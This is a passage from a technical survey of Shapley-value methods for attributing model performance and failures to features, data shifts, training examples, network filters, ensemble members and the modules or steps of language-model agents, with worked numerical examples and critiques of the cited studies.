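The swap didn't show up in the overall error because the two rooms handle only a small fraction of the procedures. Suppose they handle 2%, and the swap raises the squared error there by 50%. The overall error then rises by 1%, but its standard error over 1,000 procedures is about 4.5% if the errors are roughly normal. Random errors in other rooms hardly affect the room 6 share, because that share is close to zero for procedures there.

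Monitoring the inputs might not have caught the swap either. If hospitals use two rooms equally often, swapping their labels doesn't change how often each label appears.

Nobody knew about the other two problems beforehand. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the general anaesthesia feature's share spiked. At one hospital, the anaesthesia field was blank for some procedures. The record system normally filled in "general anesthesia" after staff wrote an induction note, but a temporary configuration fault had broken the link between the note and the field.

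The remaining problem came from a change in medical practice rather than an error in the data. One feature records whether the patient is having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring tissue in the heart. This feature lowered the model's prediction error at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually raised the error. The hospital had begun using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, which takes less time than burning it point by point. It also had better burning catheters and specialised technicians who shortened the preparation. These changes made the procedures quicker, but the model still predicted that they would be slow.

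Lundberg and colleagues compared the feature's loss shares for ablations early and late in the deployment and obtained a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The difference is convincing even if they picked the feature out of 2,185. The study does not establish how often such plots raise false alarms. With thousands of features, a hospital would need an automatic rule for choosing which to inspect, and some would look suspicious by chance.

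The study also shows that a change in a feature's share still has to be explained. A wrong label, a blank field and a change in medical practice each appeared as a feature that had started to raise the error, and the researchers had to go back to the hospital to tell them apart.

### Changes in the data as players

Another approach is to make the changes themselves the players. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. The method has four steps:

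1. Use the graph to split the distribution of the data into mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, or simply its distribution if it has none in the graph. The mechanisms are the players.
2. For each coalition, imagine data in which the mechanisms in the coalition have their new form and all the others keep their old form.
3. Estimate the model's average loss on these imaginary data. The value of the coalition is this loss minus the loss on the old data.
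4. Divide the total change in loss with the Shapley formula.

Most of the imaginary datasets never existed, so step 3 reweights the old cases. If C is the coalition and p_d is the probability (or density) that mechanism d assigns to a case, the weight is

$$w_C(x,y)=\prod_{d\in C}\frac{p_d^{\text{new}}(x,y)}{p_d^{\text{old}}(x,y)}$$

Cases that are more common under the new mechanisms get more weight. To estimate the ratios, Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell old rows from new ones. If there are as many old rows as new ones and the classifier gives a row a 75% chance of being new, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. For a variable with causes, they divide the ratio for the variable and its causes together by the ratio for the causes alone.

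In the running example, arrows lead from x₁ and x₂ to y. The three mechanisms are the distribution of x₁, the distribution of x₂ and the relation of y to both, and only the relation changes. Every coalition that contains the relation has a value of 4 and every other coalition has 0, so Shapley attribution assigns the relation the entire rise in squared error from 1 to 5.

This answer is less specific than the subtraction because it does not single out x₂, but it rules out a change in the features' distribution, which the subtraction could not do. Together, the two results give a fairly complete diagnosis. The features have the same distribution as before, but the relation of y to x₂ has changed.

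### Two changes at once

The mechanisms are most useful when several of them change. Zhang and colleagues derive the shares for a model with one feature whose mean and slope both move. In one of their test cases the model predicts 0.9x. The mean of x falls from 1 to 0.5 and the true slope falls from 1 to 0.5, while the variances of x and the noise stay at 0.5 and 0.25. (The appendix gives the old mean as 0, but its reported shares only fit a mean of 1.)

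| Mechanisms in their new form | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.265 |
| Distribution of x | 0.258 |
| Relation of y to x | 0.490 |
| Both | 0.370 |

The error rises by 0.105. Averaged over the two orders, the change in the relation contributes +0.169 and the change in the distribution of x contributes −0.064. The second share is negative because a wrong slope adds less error when x is closer to zero. Subtracting feature shares could not separate these effects, since there is only one feature.

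The same example also shows how much data the method needs. When boosted trees estimated the weights from 1,000 cases, the mean squared error of the relation's share was 0.031. This means a typical error of 0.18, which is larger than the share itself. The typical error was about 0.12 with 10,000 cases and 0.04 with 50,000. When logistic regression estimated the weights, the typical error in the share of x's distribution was about 0.063 at every sample size, so the estimates were no better than guessing zero.

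The errors with boosted trees shrink towards zero as the sample grows, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but few teams will have 50,000 labelled cases soon after a failure, and most will have more than one feature.

### Simulated shifts in images

The method did well on a simulation with five variables and 20,000 cases from each period. The model, a logistic regression, relied heavily on a feature that revealed a misleading clue about the outcome. When the clue's relation to the outcome changed, the method attributed the fall in accuracy to that mechanism, even when another mechanism changed too. Zhang and colleagues also tried scaling ordinary SHAP values to add up to the fall. This failed completely, because SHAP values cannot attribute any of the fall to the mechanism that produces the outcome.

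Another experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits in which colour is a shortcut to the label. When the relation between colour and label was changed, an ordinary network lost accuracy, and the attribution assigned all of the loss to that relation. A network trained to ignore colour lost little accuracy, and the share assigned to the relation was close to zero. The data changed in the same way both times, so the shares depend on the model and not only on the size of the shift.

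In another test, a generator produced faces with nine attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a classifier predicted gender from the image. Zhang and colleagues changed between one and six of the mechanisms behind the attributes and checked whether the method gave those mechanisms the largest shares. On average it was right 100% of the time for one change, 72% for two, and 85% to 93% for three to six. If these figures are the proportion of mechanisms identified correctly, high scores are easier to get when many mechanisms change, since choosing six of the nine at random would score 67% on average when six had changed. But the figures may also understate how well the method works, because some of the changes may not have affected accuracy, and the method should not give those large shares.

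### A wrong graph or too little overlap

The analyst has to supply the causal graph, and a wrong one can make the result misleading. Suppose that in the running example the analyst assumes the outcome y causes the features. The players are then the distribution of y and the distribution of the features given y. The outcome has a normal distribution with variance 3 in both periods, so the whole rise of 4 goes to the distribution of the features given y. An engineer might then inspect the instruments that record x₁ and x₂, even though they work correctly.

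Leaving out the graph is worse, because if the players are the separate distributions of x₁, x₂ and y, none of them has changed and the rise of 4 has no explanation. Zhang and colleagues got similarly unhelpful results when they used separate distributions in their simulations. They also note that data alone generally cannot establish the direction of causation, so the graph has to come partly from knowledge of the subject.

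Reweighting requires that anything possible in the new data also be possible in the old data. If a clinic for adults starts treating children, no weighting of its old records can show how the model performs on children.

Even when the requirement holds in theory, there may be too little overlap in practice. In the running example, switching the relation to its new form gives each validation case the weight exp(−2x₂(y − x₁)). If x₁ = x₂ = 1, an outcome of 0 has a weight of 7.4 and an outcome of 2 has a weight of 0.14, because outcomes for such cases now average 0 instead of 2. If x₂ = 2, outcomes in deployment average x₁ − 2, but only about one such validation case in 32,000 had an outcome that low. The weights have infinite variance, so a few rare cases can dominate the estimate even in a large sample.

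In this example, the analyst can easily avoid the problem by starting from the deployment cases and giving the features their old distributions, instead of starting from the validation cases and changing the outcomes. The features have not changed, so all the weights are 1. It is worth checking the largest weights in both directions before trusting either result.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) uses the same kind of switching between old and new to explain why a bank's forecast of credit losses differs between two runs. The players are inputs such as the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the model version. Banks often replace these one at a time in a fixed order. With five inputs, averaging over all orders instead takes 30 runs beyond the two being compared.

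However, some of the runs may be impossible, because a new model version may need a data format that the old portfolio lacks. Mei and Lin recommend combining inputs that depend on each other in this way into one player. They attribute forecasts rather than errors, but the advice applies equally to mechanisms that can't sensibly change separately.

### Repairing the model after blaming age

If an attribution has found the right cause, fixing that cause should restore some of the lost performance. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South, using only 250 cases from there. To create a known problem, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern training data.

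The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. The researchers then added more records of older patients from the Midwest and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the two regions' data together, or on the South alone, did not work as well.

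This is encouraging, and more studies should include such a test. The 36.6% need not match the 29.5%, because the attribution changes only the data, while the repair changes the model. But the researchers knew about the age problem because they had planted it. A control that added the same number of younger patients would also have helped, since extra training data can improve a model whatever the patients' ages. With 250 cases from the South, the 29.5% is probably very uncertain.

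The method has also helped in choosing between broad kinds of repair. For a tumour-detection task with tissue images from five hospitals, it attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to differences in the images and little to differences in how the images relate to the diagnosis. That fits earlier findings that adapting models to unlabelled images from new hospitals helps on this task.

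### A decomposition without a full graph

Few teams can draw a complete causal graph. The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) only requires the analyst to separate background variables, such as a patient's age and sex, from the remaining features, such as diagnoses.

At the top level, the method switches three parts of the data to their new form in a fixed order: the background variables, the other features given the background, and the outcome given both. Each part is assigned the change in loss that occurs when it is switched. The method does not average over orders at this level, so the chosen order can affect the attribution. In the example with two changes, switching x first assigns −0.008 to its distribution and 0.113 to the relation, instead of the Shapley shares of −0.064 and 0.169.

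At the lower level, the method uses Shapley values to divide the second and third parts among single features. Its value function measures how well a change involving only the features in S would explain where performance changed:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta_S-\Delta)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^2\right]}$$

For the part due to outcomes, Δ is the actual change in expected loss for cases with given features. Δ_S is what the change would be if the new probability of the outcome depended only on its old probability, the background variables and the features in S. A value of 1 means S explains everything, as with R-squared.

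This definition gives odd results when there are very few features. It is meant for yes-or-no outcomes, but the same calculation can be applied to the running example with squared error. The old expected outcome is x₁ + x₂, so knowing this sum and either feature gives the other. Together with the old expected outcome, either feature therefore explains the change perfectly. The old expected outcome alone explains half of it, and each feature gets a quarter. Subtracting SAGE values is clearly better here. With dozens of features, one feature and the old prediction no longer determine the rest, so the problem should be much smaller.

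The method provides confidence intervals, which is an important advantage. Feng and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was 70% accurate for patients in general but only 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the fall came from differences in the patients' features. Comparing averages did not help, because nearly every feature differed between the groups.

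The decomposition gave the largest shares to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The intervals were too wide to tell which diagnosis mattered more.

In the other study, a neural network trained on data from 3,000 people in Nebraska predicted who has public health insurance. Its accuracy was 84% there and 66% in Louisiana. This time the main cause of the drop was a change in the relation between features and outcome. Income had by far the largest share, perhaps because living costs differ between the states.

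Feng and colleagues also used repair as a test, but differently from Zhang and colleagues. For each explanation, they let a new model adjust the old predictions using only the features that explanation ranked highest, then compared the results. In a simulation, their own method's top one, two or three features gave the best repaired models. On the insurance data, its top features worked as well as or better than those from a random forest trained to predict the original model's errors. This is a sensible way to compare methods because it measures how useful an explanation is and does not require knowing the true cause.

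### Failures in part of the population

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter overall, but it could come entirely from one group of patients.

In the running example, the reversal raises the squared error by 4 on average. The increase is about 10 in the 32% of cases where x₂ is more than 1 away from zero, and about 1.2 in the rest. A Shapley share of the average loss does not show this difference.

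SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses statistical tests instead of Shapley shares. The analyst chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of performance that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has lost at least that much performance, either because its features changed or because their relation to the outcome did. If so, it tests whether a change in a few features is enough to explain the loss.

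Testing takes less data than estimating every share and does not require a full causal graph. Singh and colleagues report that targeted corrections based on SHIFT reduced the performance decay on real data. However, SHIFT flags a set of features when the data do not rule that set out as an explanation. A small sample may rule out very little, so a long list of flagged sets could reflect a lack of evidence. SHIFT also does not give shares that add up to the total, so it complements Shapley attribution more than it replaces it.

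### Waiting for the outcomes

All of these methods need outcomes from the new period. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) examines monitoring without them. It compares the distributions of SHAP values on old and new data, which detects changes in the inputs that affect the model's predictions. But it cannot predict a loss of performance without further assumptions, such as an unchanged relation between features and outcome, which does not hold in the running example.

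*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also works without outcomes. It uses decision trees to divide a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population. For a random forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the predicted malignancy rate was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. Most of the difference was explained by a single change in how many cases had normal nucleoli (small structures in the cell nucleus). This may help a hospital plan its staffing, but it does not show whether the lower rate was correct. In the running example, the average prediction is 0 both before and after the reversal, so there would be no change to explain.

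The wait for outcomes depends on the task. The time a patient spends in the operating room is known the same day, but 30-day readmission takes a month to determine. Another model by Lundberg and colleagues predicts whether kidney disease will reach its final stage within four years of a visit. If a fault entered that model's data today, the full outcomes for the first affected patients would not be known for four years, and collecting enough of them would take longer.

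It is safest to include only patients whose 30 days are over, whatever happened to them. Using every outcome known so far can badly distort the shares. A patient who returns to hospital on the third day counts as a readmission immediately, but one who stays well counts as a success only after 30 days, so in the first weeks every known outcome is a readmission. The model would seem to underestimate the risk for everyone, and features that correctly lowered a patient's predicted risk would seem to reduce the model's performance.

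When an outcome takes a long time to arrive, a team can also monitor an earlier one, such as kidney function after six months, although a feature may affect the two differently. If an expert can supply the outcome, as a pathologist can for a tissue image, the team can pay for labels on a random sample of recent cases. A few hundred would be enough to detect a change as large as the reversal of x₂. Monitoring the inputs and predictions is still worthwhile until the outcomes arrive, since it would have revealed the blank anaesthesia field on the day it appeared.

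## Attributing performance to training data, model parts and pipeline stages

The Shapley formula requires only a value for every coalition of players. The players can be training examples, parts of a neural network or stages of a pipeline, as long as the analyst can run the system with some of them missing or replaced.

Performance is often the natural total to divide among such players. A training example influences every prediction the model makes, rather than one in particular. An agent that writes a plan produces text, and Shapley values require subtraction, which is undefined for plans. In both cases, a test score provides a number to divide.

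### Training examples

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced Data Shapley, in which v(S) is the test score of a model trained only on the examples in S. It resembles a refit attribution, except that the players are training examples instead of features.

Suppose the analyst in the running example has two large, equally sized batches of training data, one from before the effect of x₂ reversed and one from after. The test data come from deployment.

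| Training data | Fitted model | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Old batch | x₁ + x₂ | 5 |
| New batch | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Both | x₁ | 2 |

The old batch raises the loss by 2 if it joins first and by 1 if it joins second, so its share is −1.5. The new batch lowers the loss by 2 if it joins first and by 3 if it joins second, so its share is 2.5. If the test data came from before the reversal, the two shares would swap. The value of a batch therefore depends on the test data, and Ghorbani and Zou stress that it also depends on the learning algorithm and the rest of the training set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) is about how the structure of the validation data distorts such values.

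Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders, as in SAGE, but retrain the model after adding each example. Once the score differs from the full model's score by no more than the noise in the test set, they stop and assign zero contribution to the remaining examples in that order. Their faster version, for models trained by gradient descent, takes one training step per example, so a single pass over the data gives a contribution for every example.

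### Finding mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example gives the model false information, so its value should be low. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on three training sets with planted errors, with 600 wrong labels among 3,000 messages for a spam filter, 100 among 1,000 flower photos, and 100 among 1,000 pictures of clothing. Checking the examples from lowest value to highest found the errors with fewer inspections than the alternatives. Ranking examples by how much the score changed when each was removed alone worked reasonably well for the flowers, but was about as good as random checking for the other two sets.

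Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the model, especially if another example contains the same error. Suppose two identical mislabelled examples together lower a model's accuracy by one point, and either alone would lower it by the same amount. Removing one leaves accuracy unchanged, so both look harmless. The Shapley value instead averages each example's effect over the orders in which the examples can be added to the dataset. Each mislabelled example lowers accuracy by one point when added before the other and has no effect when added after it, so each gets −0.5.

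Data can have a low value without being wrong. Ghorbani and Zou also treated 22 British health centres as the players in a model that predicts colon cancer, and Nottingham got a clearly negative value. Colon cancer is more common in older people, but in Nottingham's records the diagnosed patients were not significantly older than the healthy ones. Those records may be correct and still make a model meant for the whole country less accurate.

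The values can also help adapt easily collected data to a more demanding task. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 images from a web search and valued each image by its effect on accuracy for 400 images from specialists. After they dropped the images with negative values and gave more weight to those with the highest values, accuracy on other specialist images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. However, this required 400 expertly labelled images, and training directly on those might have helped more.

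### Later versions and a dispute over selection

An example's value can change when the rest of the training set does. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou therefore averaged each example's value over many possible training sets in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020). Other methods change the weights in the Shapley formula. Data Banzhaf gives every subset of the training data the same weight, and Beta Shapley can put more weight on small subsets, where a single example makes a visible difference. The values then need not add up to the model's score, which matters for paying contributors but not for finding bad labels.

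Using the values to choose training data is more controversial. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), which Zou co-wrote, has the subtitle "misleads and merits". The values can mislead when examples duplicate each other. Suppose examples A and B are copies, so that including either or both adds one point to the score, while C adds 0.4 points. The values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the two examples with the highest values, A and B, gives a score of 1, but keeping A and C would give 1.4. Data Shapley seems better suited to finding harmful examples than to choosing the best subset.

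### Clusters of training data

Using clusters of training examples as the players takes much less computation. Seven clusters have only 128 coalitions, and the fitted models can be reused for every test case. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide either a prediction or its squared error among the clusters.

One study grouped the days in a bike rental dataset by temperature and divided a linear model's prediction among the groups. The hottest days raised the predicted number of rentals on cold days. Rentals level off in very hot weather, so including those days flattens the fitted line and raises its lower end. Only attributing the model's error can show whether this improved the forecasts.

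To test the squared-error version, Brandsæter and Glad altered the outcomes of two days in one cluster. That cluster raised the error on the two affected days and lowered it on 14 unaffected ones. An average over all 16 days might have hidden the fault. Looking at single cases works well here because the nearest-neighbour model copies each prediction from the most similar day in the training data. In a linear model, two bad values would have spread a little error over every prediction.

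### Filters in a neural network

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) divides an image classifier's accuracy among its filters, the small pattern detectors that the classifier applies across an image. The method keeps the classifier's weights fixed and replaces each absent filter's output with that filter's average output over a set of validation images. This is a fixed-model attribution, with filters instead of features as the players.

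The network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible, each reducing computation roughly tenfold. In each sampled order, the algorithm starts with the full network and removes filters only until the network can no longer classify anything. It also stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100.

Accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest shares cut it from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

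Negative shares helped Ghorbani and Zou repair another network, which classified faces by gender and was right for only 54.7% of Black women. They measured its accuracy on a dataset balanced by gender and skin colour, divided that accuracy among its filters, and switched off the filters with the most negative shares. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on the network's original dataset fell only a little. These filters may have had nothing to do with race. If the network classified women as men too often, switching off almost any filter that pushed towards "man" might have helped.

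### Members of an ensemble

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, so its members are obvious players. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) averaged three methods of turning a single price forecast into a probability distribution over prices. They used Shapley values to divide the ensemble's loss among the three methods. The loss was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual price.

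Of the three methods, isotonic distributional regression accounted for over 75% of the Shapley contribution in 2023 in both Germany and Spain. It was also the most accurate on its own that year. In Germany in 2022, it still contributed by far the most, even though it was the least accurate on its own, with a loss of 10.93 compared with 10.65 and 10.86 for the other two.

This can happen when the other members make similar mistakes. Suppose two forecasts have identical errors with an average square of 1, and a third has independent errors with an average square of 1.1. The third is the least accurate but the most useful to add. Adding it to the other two lowers the ensemble's squared error from 1 to 0.57, while adding either of the identical forecasts to the remaining pair raises it from 0.53 to 0.57.

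The percentages also depend on what loss the analyst assigns to an ensemble with no members. The third forecast in this example gets 38% of the total improvement if that loss is 3 and 62% if it is 1. A figure like 75% is hard to interpret without knowing this baseline.

### Component models in a credit-loss forecast

Banks often forecast loan losses by multiplying the outputs of separate models. When the forecast is wrong, regulators want to know which model caused the error. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, divide the gap between the forecast and the actual loss among three models, which predict defaults, the proportion of a loan lost after a default, and early repayment. They remove a model by replacing its estimate with the actual outcome, so the baseline, with all three models removed, is the true loss.

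Their simplest example is a sales forecast. The actual price and volume were 1 dollar and 10 units, but the models predicted 2 dollars and 16 units. The forecast was therefore 32 dollars, 22 more than the actual 10.

| Models present | Sales | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 |
| Price | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 |
| Volume | 1 × 16 = 16 | 6 |
| Both | 2 × 16 = 32 | 22 |

The price model adds 10 if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 13. The volume model adds 6 if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, so its share is 9. Using only one order would give the price model either 10 or 16.

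The shares can also reveal errors that cancel out. If the volume model had predicted 5 units, the forecast would have been exactly right, but the shares would have been +7.5 for price and −7.5 for volume.

With three models there are only eight coalitions, and each takes a second or two to compute for 40,000 loans over 24 months. The harder problem is that nobody observes the proportion lost on a loan that didn't default. Mei and Lin use the loss model's own estimate for these loans, which can attribute error to the wrong model. Suppose a bank has 100 loans of 1,000 dollars each. The default model gives every loan a 2% chance of default, and two loans do default. The bank loses 40% of each, but the loss model predicted 60%, so the forecast loss is 1,200 dollars and the actual loss is 800. The default model predicted the right number of defaults, yet it is assigned 196 dollars of the 400-dollar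 error, because the 98 loans that didn't default keep the mistaken 60% even when the analyst replaces the loss model's predictions with observed losses.

### Modules of a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model works through a task in several steps, often using tools. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the success rate of such agents among four modules: planning, reasoning, action, and reflection on earlier failures. Its benchmark, CapaBench, has over 1,500 tasks.

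A coalition is the set of modules that run on the model under test. The remaining modules run on a weak default model, Llama 3 8B. Four modules give 16 configurations, each of which has to attempt all the tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the shares in percentage points:

| Task | Default model | Claude in all modules | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
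| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |

The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the shares still show that the bottleneck depends on the task. They can also locate the module behind a failure. In ticket ordering, switching all the modules to the larger Llama 3 70B cut success from 19.9% to 1.6%. The action module's share was −27.5 points, so an engineer would know to check it first.

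These shares measure the gain from upgrading a module, not from having it at all, so reflection gets a small share partly because the default model reflects too. The shares also depend on which model is the default. When Yang and colleagues switched the default model to GPT-3.5 Turbo for one set of tasks, 92% of the pairs of tested models kept their order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with 50% expected by chance.

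They also built agents from the modules with the highest shares, whichever model each came from. These mixed agents beat the best single model on four of the seven tasks and matched it on two. In mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, against 86.6% for the best single model. The shares come from modules working alongside Llama 3 8B, so they can't fully predict how modules from different strong models will work together.

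### Tools and teams of agents

*AgentSHAP* (2025) treats an agent's tools as the players and withholds some of them in each run. It samples coalitions, so eight tools take about 130 runs instead of 256. Its value function is the similarity between the agent's answer and the answer it gives with all the tools. This attributes the agent's output rather than its performance, so a faulty tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer can get a large positive share.

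In a team of agents, the total to be divided is usually the team's success. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses an approximation of Shapley values to train such teams. Each worker's credit is the fall in the team's score when that worker alone is missing. This takes little computation, but if two workers both find the right answer, neither gets credit, because the team still succeeds when only one of them is missing. The agent that plans the work gets credit in proportion to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, so its own credit is never negative, however badly it divides the task.

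*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues against rerunning teams, because reruns require many model calls and removing one agent changes everything the later agents read. Its algorithm, SLIC, examines a single run. A language model traces each valuable part of the final answer back through the messages, identifies which agents were needed to support it, and divides the credit among them. For a team of three agents answering medical questions, SLIC used 85.7% fewer model calls than exhaustive Shapley calculation, and its rankings agreed well with the exhaustive ones (a Kendall correlation of 0.81).

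This is a big saving, but SLIC shows what went into the answer, not what would have happened without a given agent. The SLIC paper found that some agents in larger teams contributed little content but did a lot of damage when they failed.

### Naming the step that went wrong

A developer with one failed run may just want to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, partly because several agents had often made mistakes in the same run.

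The best automated methods in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher step accuracies with newer models, up to 52.4% on the shorter logs (33 of 63) and 39.3% on the longer ones (11 of 28). With only 28 longer logs, the second figure could easily be off by 15 points or more.

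When two errors cause a failure together, identifying only one leaves out part of the cause. Shapley values can divide responsibility between them, but the total being divided needs to be chosen carefully. If a team scores 0 with all its agents and 0 with none, the agents' shares of the score must add up to zero. This may be one reason why *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values only when the team succeeds.

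*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the probability of failure among the steps of a failed agent run, which are the players. Steps in the coalition stay as they were, and the agent redoes the others. In one synthetic test, the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it.

| Steps kept from the failed run | Probability of failure |
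|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping a step adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if it joins first and 0.70 if it joins second, so each step's share is the average, 0.455. Shah's sampling algorithm estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The definition in Who&When would cover only the earlier error, although fixing either would have prevented the failure. Knowing one error is enough for a quick repair, but a developer who wants a more reliable agent should know about both.

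So far, the evidence for this method comes only from synthetic cases. It is also unsuitable for tools with real side effects, because the repeated runs could issue the same refund 200 times. Repeating a decision also cannot expose an error that the agent makes every time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an outdated search result that leads to a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent then carries out. If the search always returns the same outdated page and the planner always relies on it, the probability of failure is 1 for every coalition, so every step gets a share of zero. Replacing the page with a current one would reveal the cause, but only if the developer thinks to treat the search result as a player.

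## What a share of performance does not show

At validation, the running example's model has an R-squared of 2/3, and each feature gets a share of 1/3. Neither feature gets the remaining 1/3. Shapley shares add up to the model's performance minus the baseline, so they never include the gap between the model's performance and that of perfect predictions.

### The error that no feature receives

The missing third can have quite different causes. Keep the model f = x₁ + x₂, and let x₃ be an independent feature with variance 1 that nobody has recorded:

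| True outcome | What the model lacks | What would reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + noise | Nothing | Nothing |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | A feature | Recording x₃ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | A term for the interaction | A better model of the same features |

In every row, the average squared error is 3 with no features, 2 with either feature alone and 1 with both. SAGE therefore gives the same shares in all three situations.

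Fitting a more flexible model to the same features would reveal the missing interaction, because R-squared would rise to 1. Noise and a missing feature are harder to tell apart. If many cases have the same x₁ and x₂, the spread of their outcomes shows how much error is unavoidable with these two features, but not whether some other feature would explain that error.

The same gap matters when a model fails. In deployment the squared error is 5, and the shares of 1 and −3 explain only why it is 2 higher than the baseline loss of 3. To explain the whole 5, an engineer can compare the model with the best possible one, which has a loss of 1. The difference of 4 is avoidable and, as the comparison with refitting showed, due entirely to x₂. The remaining 1 is noise, so it would be wrong to attribute it to a feature.

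### Interactions and the exclusive-or

The two coins that determined y only together were an example of the exclusive-or, in which y is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Each coin got half of the one bit of information about y, as did each of two exact copies of y. That half is easy to misread for the exclusive-or, because either coin alone gives no information about y.

Interaction values distinguish these situations. The interaction of two features is the performance they add jointly minus what each adds alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the exclusive-or, where each feature is useful only with the other, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the copies, which are redundant. The Shapley formula splits the interaction equally, so each feature gets 0 + ½ = ½ in the first case and 1 − ½ = ½ in the second.

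The framework of Fumagalli and colleagues puts a feature's Shapley share between two simpler numbers, the effect of adding the feature first and the effect of adding it last. These effects are 0 and 1 for the exclusive-or, and 1 and 0 for the copies. Reporting both with the share takes little extra work and prevents most misreadings.

Interactions also matter when a language model rates the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Alone, "but" lowers the rating, yet its Shapley share is positive because it has strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This example attributes the model's output, but the calculation works the same way for a loss.

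The drawback is the number of interactions, since ten features have 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Looking only at pairs can miss the important group. For example, if y is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, no pair of bits predicts y without the third, so all the pairwise interactions calculated in this way are zero.

### Averaging comparisons that nobody asked for

Kumar and colleagues make a broader objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Each step in a Shapley calculation makes such a comparison, between a model with certain features and a model with one more. A user may well care about one of these comparisons, but it is unclear why anyone would want the average of all of them. The proxy's 40.5%, for example, is the average of 81% and zero.

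The average is meaningful to someone who doesn't know which other features will be available, but that situation is unusual. A better reply is that the comparisons often agree. In deployment, x₂ raises the average loss by 3 whether it joins first or second, so the average matches both comparisons. The order also makes no difference in any additive model with independent features under squared error. When the comparisons disagree widely, Kumar and colleagues are right, and the analyst should report the comparison that matters for the decision.

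Some of their other criticisms lose force when the total is a loss. They point out that SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may be a value that nobody expected. But the baseline loss comes from always predicting the average, which someone could actually do. They also question the linearity axiom, because the sum of two games usually means nothing. For losses it means something very ordinary, since the loss over two days is the sum of the losses on each day. (This defence does not cover AUC or the Sharpe ratio.)

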